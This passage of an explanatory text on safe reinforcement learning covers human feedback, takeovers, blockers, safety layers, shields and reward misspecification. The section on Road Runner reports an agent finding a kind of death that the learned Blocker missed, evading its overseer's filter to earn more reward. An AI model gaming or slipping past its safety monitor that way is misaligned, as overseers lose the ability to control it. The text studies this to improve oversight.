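One of the researchers acted as the operator, either from the first episode or after 20 to 25 episodes of ordinary learning. Sessions took about 8 minutes for Mountain Car and 15 for cart-pole. Agents using either action biasing or control sharing earned more reward than SARSA(λ) alone, and almost twice as much even in the least clear case. Each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and the operator knew exactly how the system worked.

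### Labelling recordings

The operator can give feedback on a recording instead of reacting in real time. *FRESH* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) stored the agent's experience and showed parts of it to an operator, who gave feedback on the states and actions. Since the operator can point to the step being judged, the program doesn't need to estimate the operator's reaction time. But the operator has to find the important steps, which may be harder than pressing a key when something looks wrong.

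A neural network learns from these labels to predict feedback for states and actions the operator hasn't seen. *FRESH* trains several such networks and uses their disagreement to measure confidence, because when they disagree, the labels probably contain little information about the situation. The program then converts the predictions into a shaping term and adds it to the game's reward.

*FRESH* was tested on the Atari games Bowling and Skiing, in which the reward comes long after the actions that earned it. In both games, it scored much higher than leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms that didn't use human feedback. It beat a human expert by 21.4% in Bowling and did about as well as one in Skiing. So adding predicted feedback to the reward can work well, although this method was the weakest of the four in Knox and Stone's tests.

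### Using data on what people normally do

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use records of ordinary human behaviour instead of asking people to judge the agent. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so an agent should be able to learn what to avoid from these records, even if the people in them have a different goal.

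Wu and Lin's program first counts how often people took each action in each state, then turns the counts into probabilities using a formula from Advise, a method that allows for mistakes in human feedback. With their confidence setting of 0.95, each extra observation of an action makes it 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely relative to the others. Two extra observations make it 361 times as likely, so a few records can produce a very confident model.

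The program then compares these probabilities with the agent's. It measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match:

- F = −c₁D for an action that people almost never take and the agent takes more often than they do
- F = +c₂D for an action that people nearly always take and the agent takes less often than they do
- F = 0 otherwise

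Suppose people choose route B over route A 99% of the time, and the robot chooses route A 90% of the time. D is then about 3.8. If c₁ and c₂ are both 1, route A loses 3.8 and route B gains 3.8, which easily outweighs route A's advantage of 2 in task return.

But the shaping term shrinks as the robot improves. Once the robot takes route A only 10% of the time, D is about 0.14, and the penalty and bonus together make a difference of only 0.29, which is too small to outweigh the task reward's preference for route A. With these constants, the robot would end up crossing the hazard on more than a third of its trips. Larger constants would reduce that share, so the designer still has to decide how much safety is worth.

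Wu and Lin tested ethics shaping on two driving tasks. In both, the task reward subtracts 20 for a collision and adds 0.5 for driving straight. In the first, injured cats sometimes lie in the road, and hitting them doesn't affect the task reward. Ethics shaping greatly reduced the number of cats the car hit, with no significant change in collisions or total task reward. In the second, the car could rescue elderly people with dementia by driving through their positions. With ethics shaping, it rescued many more. Its task reward was slightly lower because it had to change lanes to reach them, and collisions stayed about the same.

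A program generated the "human" data in these experiments. In the experiment with cats, it gave first priority to avoiding cats and second to avoiding other cars, with some randomness. The experiments show that the method can recover a rule researchers put into the data, but they don't test whether records of real drivers contain such a rule clearly enough. Real data would also include actions that are rare but harmless. If people in a hurry seldom take the long way around, the method may penalise route C.

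### Taking over as a form of feedback

An operator who can control the robot may prefer to take over when it is about to fail. The takeover shows that something was going wrong and, unlike blocking a dangerous action, also shows the robot what to do instead.

Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, use both parts of this information. Their robot arm starts with a policy that copies 20 human demonstrations. That policy stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains a second network to correct its movements. The operator takes over when the arm seems likely to fail, cause damage or get into a position it can't recover from, and lets go once it can continue. The second network learns to imitate the operator's corrections, and the steps just before the takeover lose some reward:

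shaped reward = task reward − λρ^i

Here i is 0 for the last step before the takeover, 1 for the step before that, and so on. λ sets the size of the penalty, and ρ sets how fast it shrinks for earlier steps, which are less certain to have contributed to the problem. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the reward drops by 1 at the last step, 0.5 at the step before it, and 0.25 at the step before that.

Iavorskaia and colleagues penalise only the first few interventions in each episode, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for finishing the task. In the example, each penalty is 1.75. If success earns 10, six penalties would total 10.5 and leave a successful episode with a lower reward than one in which the arm earned nothing. With a limit of two penalised interventions, the penalties total 3.5 and the successful episode still earns 6.5.

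The penalties in the experiments were much smaller. With λ = 0.05, ρ = 0.6 and three penalised steps, each intervention reduced the reward by about 0.1, while a success added 10 and a failure subtracted 2. Cancelling one success would have taken about a hundred interventions, so the limit of two probably made little difference at these settings. It would matter more with a larger λ.

The team trained the arm for 20 minutes on an easy peg-insertion task and for 45 minutes on each of the others. The table gives success rates. HIL-SERL, the main comparison, also learns from human interventions but trains the whole policy.

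| Task | Copied policy | Res-HIL, 10 minutes | Res-HIL, final | HIL-SERL, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insert a peg, easy | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insert a peg, hard | 28% | 64% | 96% | 94% |
| Insert a vent lid | 44% | 50% | 100% | 84% |
| Route and plug in a cable, two cameras | 46% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Route and plug in a cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 100% | 0% |

The team removed one part of the method at a time on the easy peg task to see which parts mattered. The full method reached 100% in 8 minutes. Without the intervention penalties, the arm reached 92% after 30 minutes, was still improving unreliably, and kept needing help. Without learning to imitate the corrections, it reached only 20%. The penalties made training much faster, but the arm learned more from being shown what to do.

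### When the operator takes over late

The arm makes seven decisions a second, so the three penalised steps cover less than half a second. If the operator takes two seconds to notice a mistake, the mistake is about 14 steps back and gets no direct penalty. Value learning can pass some of the penalty back to the mistake, but the steps just before the takeover still lose reward, even if the arm was already recovering.

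A longer window has the opposite problem. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied late takeovers in imitation learning, where the agent copies the operator's corrections. They tried an earlier method that treats a fixed window before each takeover as bad. Labelling the last 30 steps as bad worked poorly because many were fine. Using a short window and labelling everything outside it as good also worked poorly, because those steps included mistakes the operator had been slow to notice.

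LfDI compares whole stretches of driving. After a takeover, the operator rates how late it was on a four-grade scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that the takeover couldn't prevent. If the operator let serious errors build up before taking over, that stretch must contain more error than one in which an equally or more attentive operator saw no need to step in. A network learns a cost for each step so that the total costs of the stretches agree with these comparisons. Steps that also occur in trouble-free stretches should end up with low costs, even if they came just before a takeover.

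Human operators supervised a simulated car in three settings. The table shows how often the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Setting | Copying corrections only | Fixed window | LfDI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 44% | 40% |

The fixed window used here labelled a step as good only if it came more than 30 steps before a takeover. This helped a little at the roundabout but made the highway car faster and more reckless. LfDI's advantage on the highway depended partly on the operators' ratings. When Zhu and colleagues replaced those ratings with the attention level they had asked the operators to aim for, the failure rate rose from 34% to 58%.

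They also measured how delayed takeovers affected learning on a simulated humanoid, with a program deciding when to take over. The agents copied the same amount of expert data in each case, but earned an average reward of 4,165 when takeovers came early, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 when they came late. When takeovers come late, the agent mostly sees how to escape from trouble and gets fewer examples of how to avoid it.

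## Why the agent may have to meet a danger to learn it

An agent receives a penalty only after it has done what the operator wanted to prevent. When the operator added a penalty of 20 to the hazard, the three-route robot crossed the hazard twice more before switching routes, even though the penalty was in the right place and large enough.

The robot is a model-free agent, one that learns from rewards without building a model of its surroundings. Such an agent can learn to avoid a dangerous action only after trying that action or a similar one. Learning this can take many trips because slips happen by chance. The robot slips on one trip in ten along route B, so after ten trips there is a 35% chance that it has never slipped and values the route at 5. On route C, the first slip takes about 100 trips on average.

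Exploration causes more accidents. Suppose the robot has learned that route B is best but still picks one of its four choices at random on 10% of trips. It then takes route A, which always involves a crossing, on 2.5% of trips, or 25 in every 1,000 on average. Exploring less would prevent some of these crossings, but the robot would be slower to discover better routes.

### Penalties with and without blocking

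Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a human overseer could prevent even the first accident. They used three Atari games and declared one outcome in each to be a catastrophe:

- In Pong, the agent's paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the agent shoots its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the agent loses a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it.

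The agent could avoid each of these outcomes by changing its action at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game. Saunders and colleagues deliberately left out outcomes such as losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers, watching every frame of a slowed-down game for the first 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the overseer and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Saunders and colleagues set it to block doubtful actions, because missing a catastrophe was worse than stopping a harmless move.

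The agents trained for comparison received the penalties but had no Blocker after the human left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in a whole episode, so no later reward could make a catastrophe worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the learning program cut every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty couldn't be that large.

| Game | No oversight | Penalties only | Penalties and blocking |
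| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | over 10,000 catastrophes | far fewer, but continuing | 0 |
| Space Invaders | over 10,000 catastrophes | far fewer, but continuing | 0 |
| Road Runner | over 10,000 catastrophes (0.005 per frame) | far fewer, but continuing | 0.0001 per frame |

The blocked agents improved faster than the agents that only received penalties, and they reached much higher scores. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that weren't used to train it, including one that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

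### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at a precise moment on the first level, because the game then repeats part of that level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The agent could therefore earn more reward if it found a kind of death that the Blocker missed.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. The agent then began running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. At the lower rate, the agent would still die about 1,600 times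 in another 16 million frames.

### What the labels cost

The overseer has to keep watching until the Blocker has enough examples of catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and 120 examples of these attempts were enough. The overseer therefore needed about 4.4 hours.

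The human needed little time because a new agent makes many mistakes. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to stay out of the zone, and it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days. Dangers that are hard to reach also take more human time. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from, and watching that many frames would take a person at least a year. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with agents that run into many catastrophes early, while the human is there to block them.

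### Correcting actions instead of penalizing them

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) compares tuned penalties with a program that corrects the agent's actions. In two of the four simulated tasks, the agent had to keep a ball near a moving target without letting the ball leave a line segment or a cube. In the other two, it had to steer a spaceship to a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. A violation ended the episode.

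The agent received a penalty whenever it was within a set margin of the boundary. The penalty was on the same scale as the task reward, 1 for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship. Dalal and colleagues trained ten agents with each of six margins, from 0.08 to 0.23. The ball's region and the corridor were each 1 unit wide. With every margin, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation. The best margin differed from task to task, with no clear trend.

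In the spaceship tasks, agents with penalties had very negative returns and did no better than agents without them. Hitting a wall ended the episode, so a ship penalized 1,000 at each step near the wall may have had a reason to crash. Dalal and colleagues varied only the margin, and a different penalty size might have worked better.

Their alternative, a safety layer, changes an unsafe action before the agent carries it out. It predicts a measured quantity c, such as position, one step ahead:

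c(next) ≈ c(now) + g(s) · a

Here a is the action, and a small neural network computes g(s), the effect of the action in state s. If the prediction exceeds the limit, the layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings the prediction back within the limit. Suppose a robot is at position 0.85, its limit is 0.9, and each unit of speed moves it 0.1 during the step. If the policy chooses a speed of 1, the predicted position is 0.95, so the layer reduces the speed to 0.5.

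With the safety layer, none of the ten agents in any task broke a constraint during reinforcement learning. The agents also learned faster, and in the spaceship tasks no other version learned to reach the target reliably.

But the network that computes g(s) needed its own training data. Dalal and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, ending an episode whenever the agent crossed a boundary. The count of zero violations excludes any in those episodes. They say a real operator can set a cautious limit and have a backup controller take over when the system reaches it, as in data centre cooling. The method also assumes that a correction in the last step or last few steps is enough to prevent a violation, so it suits a slow robot better than a heavy car at speed.

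### Forgetting a danger

The agents that Saunders and colleagues trained with penalties alone learned to avoid most catastrophes but kept causing some. One likely explanation is that the agents chose their actions partly at random, so they might sometimes pick a bad one. Another is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier lessons as it trains on new data.

Researchers counted how often trained Pong agents tried to enter the forbidden zone while the Blocker was still stopping them. They did this with the randomness, the learning, or both removed.

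| Choice of action | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partly random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did, which suggests that the agent was forgetting. When an agent that had mastered the game went on learning, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

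When a robot's estimates come from a neural network, training on safe trips can also change the estimate for the hazard, and nothing corrects the change unless the robot crosses the hazard again. A robot that keeps its estimates in a table doesn't have this problem. Training the network on stored trips as well only postpones the problem if the store is limited. If the robot keeps its last 1,000 trips, it loses the record of its last crossing after 1,000 safe trips.

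Zachary Lipton and colleagues described this cycle in 2016 and proposed a shaping term called intrinsic fear. A second network learns to predict the probability d(s) that the agent is within a few steps of a catastrophe. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states from two separate stores, so safe experience can't crowd out the dangerous examples. The agent then learns from the target

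r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λd(s′)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 10 and the network gives a state a danger of 0.8, the agent loses 8 for entering it. Deep Q-learners with intrinsic fear solved simple tasks in which ordinary ones kept returning to catastrophes, and they did better on several Atari games. Intrinsic fear helps an agent remember dangers, but the agent still has to cause some catastrophes to provide the first examples.

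### The safety paradox

*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related problem that can arise even if the agent forgets nothing. Its agents learn a separate danger score for each state, which is the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ at 0.97, a violation 10 steps away gives a score of 0.74, one 100 steps away gives 0.05, and no violation gives 0. The agent uses this score to decide which actions are safe enough to consider.

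When a policy becomes safer, violations come later and at less predictable times, so the score is harder to estimate from the same number of trials. In a random-walk example from Yang and colleagues, a robot starts ten cells from a hazard and at each step moves one cell closer with probability 0.9, and one cell away otherwise. It reaches the hazard after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the probability of moving closer falls to 0.6, the average rises to 50 steps and the standard deviation to about 35. With 100 trials, the expected error in the score rises from about 0.6% to about 5%.

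What they prove concerns an upper bound on this error:

|ln γ| σ / √K + (ln γ)² σ² / γ^μ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the number of steps to the first violation, and K is the number of trials. The bound grows as the policy gets safer. In the random walk, it goes from about 2% to over 500%, but the actual error grows much less. The proof also covers only states far from a violation from which the current policy will eventually cause one.

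A less accurate score can make the policy less safe. An agent that wrongly scores a shortcut as safe will take it and have accidents until the score becomes accurate again. In the experiments, agents trained without a remedy still had sudden rises in violations near the end of training.

The remedy is a second policy that tries to cause violations while staying close to the main one. This second policy starts collecting half of the data when the agent judges more than 95% of its recent actions to be safe. The program reweights these samples so that they don't distort the estimates for the main policy. For example, an action that the second policy takes with probability 0.5 and the main policy takes with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 0.2.

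Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated tasks. On average, it had the fewest violations and nearly the highest return. In most tasks, the stored data held about ten times as many violations with the second policy as without it. The table gives the average number of violating steps per episode near the end of training for some of the tasks. The fixed-penalty agent used a different learning algorithm.

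| Task | Fixed penalty | Danger score only | Danger score and second policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive to a goal past hazards | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Push a box past hazards | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The fixed penalty did slightly better on the pushing task, although results there varied widely between the five runs. These figures are for the main policy and don't include the violations that the second policy is designed to cause. Yang and colleagues intend the method for simulators, where those violations do no harm.

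### Simulated and imagined accidents

In a simulator, an agent can run into a penalty thousands of times without hurting anyone, but what it learns there may not carry over to the real world. Saunders and colleagues argued in 2017 that simulating people accurately was infeasible for many tasks, and that safety mattered most in tasks involving people.

*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes an early way to get an operator's labels for dangers the agent has never met. The method, ReQueST, starts with a model of the environment trained on random behaviour or safe demonstrations. It uses this model to generate imagined behaviour, which the operator labels, and trains a reward model on the labels. The agent starts acting only when the operator is satisfied with the reward model, and it uses both models to plan.

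The method generates four kinds of imagined behaviour, each for its own purpose. On some examples, the predictions of several reward models differ, so a label is especially informative. Examples with a high predicted reward can reveal behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. Those with a low predicted reward often show dangers, and unfamiliar ones widen the range of situations the operator sees.

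In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. During training it started near the goal and far from the trap, so methods that learned from its actual behaviour found the goal but never learned about the trap. During testing it started near the trap. With enough labels, the ReQueST agent avoided the trap every time, while the agents trained by other methods crashed in most attempts. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game, where the agent had to stay off the grass.

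Both tests used a program in place of a human operator. The method also depends on the model of the environment being accurate near the danger. If that model was trained only on safe demonstrations, it has to extrapolate to predict a skid, and the operator may be labelling skids that couldn't happen.

### Safety filters

A safety filter, such as Dalal's safety layer or Saunders's Blocker, checks each action and replaces any that could lead to a violation. Engineers have often assumed that filtering interferes with learning and so lowers the return an agent can eventually reach.

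Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter has no such cost in the long run. They first define the largest set of states from which an agent can stay safe for ever. A perfect filter allows every action that is certain to keep the agent in this set and replaces every other action with one that does. The proof also assumes that:

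- every episode starts inside the set
- the rewards are bounded
- the environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time.

The argument treats the filter as part of the environment. Whatever action the agent chooses, the filter outputs a safe one, so the agent can't leave the set. The agent can still choose every safe action, so it can still follow the best safe policy. An algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary tasks of this kind will also find the best safe policy here. The policy still needs the same filter after training.

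For the robot with three routes, a perfect filter blocks every route, as would a limit of zero entries into the hazard. The filtered robot performs as well as the best policy that carries no risk, but it never does its job.

The robot also needs the filter permanently. Suppose a looser filter allows route C and sends the robot along it whenever it chooses route A or B. All three choices then return 1, so the robot has no reason to prefer C. If the operator removes the filter, the robot may cross the hazard. The overseers in Saunders's experiments added a penalty to each block, which gives the agent a reason to stop choosing the blocked action.

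Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal past pillars or drive around a circle inside walls. One filter simulated the chosen action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on either task. The other filter relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method. The filtered agents earned returns at least as high as the unfiltered ones. In the circle task, the agent with the first filter learned faster and reached a higher return, probably because it spent less time on attempts that would have hit the wall.

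Both filters had learned their fallback policy and safety estimates in a simulator, and the count of zero violations excludes any that occurred during that training. An operator without a good simulator would have to build the filter another way.

### Penalties compared with shields

A shield is a kind of safety filter from research on formal rules for software. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares a shield with tuned penalties on several small simulated tasks. The shield uses a backup policy trained to minimize the chance of a violation. It allows an action if the risk of taking it and then switching to the backup policy is low enough. Unlike Oh's perfect filter, the shield accepts a small total risk per episode, such as 5%.

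The operator has to divide this risk among the steps. An equal split of 5% over 400 steps allows only 0.0125% per step, which Goodall and Belardinelli say is usually too cautious. They keep a running budget and subtract only the immediate risk of each step.

When their shield rejects an action, it also moves the agent's value for that action towards 0. If all rewards are zero or positive, no safe action has a value below 0, so the agent learns to stop proposing the rejected one. This could fail with the three-route robot's step penalties, because a safe action can then have a negative value, which is lower than the rejected action's 0.

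Each entry in the table gives the return and then the share of episodes without a violation. The penalty was 10 in all of these tasks, and the shield had no model of the environment.

| Task | No penalty | Penalty | Shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross a bridge past lava | 0.30, 37% | 1.00, 99.8% | 1.00, 99.8% |
| Small grid, wait one step on a marked cell | 1.00, 8% | 1.00, 99.6% | 0.94, 99.6% |
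| Larger grid, avoid marked cells | 32.7, 0% | 20.5, 87.7% | 21.4, 98.0% |
| Larger grid, visit a second kind of cell soon after a marked one | 32.7, 0% | 22.4, 94.7% | 26.5, 97.9% |
| Small version of Pacman | 0.99, 40% | 0.93, 88.3% | 0.91, 89.4% |

On the first two tasks, the penalty did as well as the shield or slightly better. The shield did clearly better on the larger grid. In Pacman, neither method reached the required 99%, but a shield with an exact model of the game kept 99.7% of episodes safe, and the agent still collected nearly all the reward.

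Shields can also lower the return. Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents to drive to goals past hazards and fragile objects, using camera images. The shield cut the violation rate from 0.188 to 0.021, but the return fell from 20.6 to 7.9. With an adaptive penalty, the violation rate was 0.034 and the return was 12.7. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, because the shield had to learn which actions were safe and was far from perfect. Agents may also have needed to break the rules to earn some of the lost return.

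The figures for the small tasks cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they leave out earlier accidents. Of the three versions of the shield, only the one that is given the environment's transition probabilities in advance guarantees the chosen level of safety from the first episode. The other two have to estimate the risks from experience, which can include violations.

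## When the marks do not say what the operator meant

Penalties, filters and shields all rely on the operator's description of danger. If that description is wrong, an agent that learns from it perfectly will still behave badly.

Suppose the operator of the three-route robot is content with route B and has set the hazard penalty at 10, which makes route B the best. The table shows four mistakes, each a single change to this set-up, and the resulting returns of the three routes.

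| Error | Change to the example | A | B | C | Robot takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Penalty of 10 for the hazard | −3 | 4 | 0.9 | B |
| Danger left unmarked | Acid spills on route B and carries no penalty | −3 | 4 | 0.9 | B, through the acid |
| Harmless state marked | A dry cell on route B carries a penalty of 5 | −3 | −1 | 0.9 | C |
| Mark tied to a feature that only accompanies danger | The penalty is for touching the yellow tape around the hazard, and the tape comes off | 7 | 5 | 1 | A |
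| Wrong trade-off | The hazard penalty is 2 instead of 10 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.98 | A |

The first two rows have the same returns, so an operator who looks only at rewards can't tell that the robot is driving through acid.

Published rewards for self-driving cars contain several of these errors. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if only collisions are penalized, a drive full of near-collisions scores the same as a careful one. Some designers fix this with a penalty that grows as the time to collision shrinks. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward that penalizes the harmless act of changing lanes and so discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

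### Treating the reward as evidence

An operator can't mark a danger they didn't think of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should allow for this. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. The reward contains no useful information about lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight through.

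Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

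Suppose the operator of the three-route robot could have written a hazard penalty of 0, 10, 60 or 200. These lead the robot to route A, route B, route C and staying at the start. The operator wrote 10. If β is 1 and all four values were equally likely beforehand to be the true penalty, the robot can work out what the operator probably meant:

| True penalty | True return of route B | Chance the operator would write 10 | Probability after seeing the 10 |
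| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 12% | 10% |
| 10 | 4 | 94% | 79% |
| 60 | −1 | 13% | 11% |
| 200 | −15 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The robot can be fairly confident about the hazard's penalty, because 10 would have been a poor choice if the true penalty were different. But the training building had no acid, so every acid penalty leads to the same behaviour there, and the operator's choice gives no evidence about acid. If acid penalties of 0, 10, 60 and 200 were equally likely before the operator chose, they still are.

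Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot act on this uncertainty by planning for the worst case among the plausible rewards, because maximising the expected reward would only replace the unknown acid penalty with its average. A naive version of this makes the robot too cautious even in the building the operator designed for. A hazard penalty of 60 is still plausible, and at 60 route B returns −1 while route C returns 0.4, so the robot would abandon route B.

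Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that results depend on what the rewards are measured against, and they got the best results by measuring against the average behaviour in training. In the example, this means subtracting route B's return under each plausible penalty. Route B then scores 0 in every case, while at worst route C scores −4 and route A −52, so the robot keeps to route B. If acid covers part of route B, that route's worst case falls to −200 and the robot takes route C.

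"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on randomly generated grid maps and counted the runs in which the robot touched lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot could recognise each type of terrain, the method reliably avoided lava that a robot that took its reward literally drove into.

Another test concerned a mark tied to the wrong feature. The robot had two sensors that classified every training cell the same way, so a reward based on either would have worked equally well. In the test maps, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. A robot that took the reward literally could mistake such a cell for the target and drive to it. The cautious robot drove to a cell that both sensors classified as the target.

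In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each cell. When the designer's reward used these numbers directly, the method worked almost as well as before. Both the literal and the cautious robot did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on the label. The literal robot was fairly likely to meet at least one lava cell that the classifier had labelled as a target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and work out how uncertain that reward was.

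Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold, as well as unfamiliar bad ones. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer about whatever it is unsure of. The inference is also slow in large environments because it requires solving a planning problem for many possible rewards.

It also can't help with a danger that was present in training. If the operator wrote no penalty for the hazard and let the robot take route A, the same calculation would make a true penalty of 0 by far the most likely. The robot would conclude that the operator doesn't mind the hazard, but the operator might not have noticed it.

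### What a penalty implies about acceptable risk

Wrong trade-offs are harder to see than missing marks, because the operator has marked the right state and a penalty of 10 looks as reasonable as one of 1,000. The operator can check a penalty by calculating the risk above which the robot would stay at home. Route B earns 5 before any penalty, so with a hazard penalty of 10, the robot will take the route if it slips on fewer than half of its trips. With a penalty of 60, it will accept a risk of up to 1 in 12. An operator who would cancel the trip at a risk of 1 in 1,000 needs a penalty of 5,000.

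Knox and colleagues applied this test to published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared three outcomes: a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and staying parked. They then solved for the success probability q at which driving and staying parked have the same return:

return of staying parked = q × return of success + (1 − q) × return of crashing

Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 100 for a crash. A successful trip returns 10, a crash halfway returns 5 − 100 = −95, and staying parked returns 0. Driving and parking have the same average return when there are 9.5 successful trips for each crash, or one crash per 100 kilometres. A car that crashes less often than that does better by driving than by staying parked.

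Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and examined 10 closely, 9 of which gave enough detail for the calculation. Under 7 of the 9 rewards, a car earned more by crashing halfway than by staying parked. None of the 9 required a car to crash less often than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would be acceptable. One of the 9 was for a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it, but the others were for ordinary driving.

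Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic penalty can discourage a beginner from moving at all. They suggest starting from a competent policy or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training. Either way, the designer still has to write down the true value, because a low penalty that helps early training shouldn't also be used to judge the finished car.

The risk calculation is one of eight checks in the paper. A reward that fails any of the first four in the table has a fault, and failing any of the rest is a warning.

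| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for driving papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely discussed a guarantee |
| Preferences | The reward ranks two trips differently from almost everyone | 7 of 9 |
| Risk | The reward accepts more risk than people do | 9 of 9 |
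| Loopholes | Learned behaviour is bad and earns more than a corrected version | No catastrophic cases |
| Missing outcomes | Something that matters, such as passenger comfort, has no effect on the reward | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer changed the reward until the agent did well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
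| Incomplete description | The paper omits the full reward, discount factor, time step or ending conditions | 9 of 10 |

A designer can easily get a trade-off wrong by counting the same harm twice. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car, so their total may be larger than the designer intended. If the operator of the three-route robot penalises both the hazard cell and the step into it by 10 each, the total penalty is 20.

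### Tuning a reward until it works

Most designers choose reward values by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. They then watched 30 people do it, most of them PhD students. The participants came from four American universities and had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research.

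Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it wasn't hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

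Of the 30 final rewards, 16 (53%) encoded the wrong task, meaning that the best policy under the reward scored worse than the best possible policy in at least one layout of the game. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were correct. Most of the failures appeared only when the food and water were far apart, so an operator who tested only neighbouring corners would have approved most of the faulty rewards.

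One participant gave the agent these rewards for each step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each value looks sensible on its own, with the highest for being neither hungry nor thirsty and the lowest for being both. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps at the water, but if it goes to the food, it risks becoming thirsty and losing 1 at each step of the walk back.

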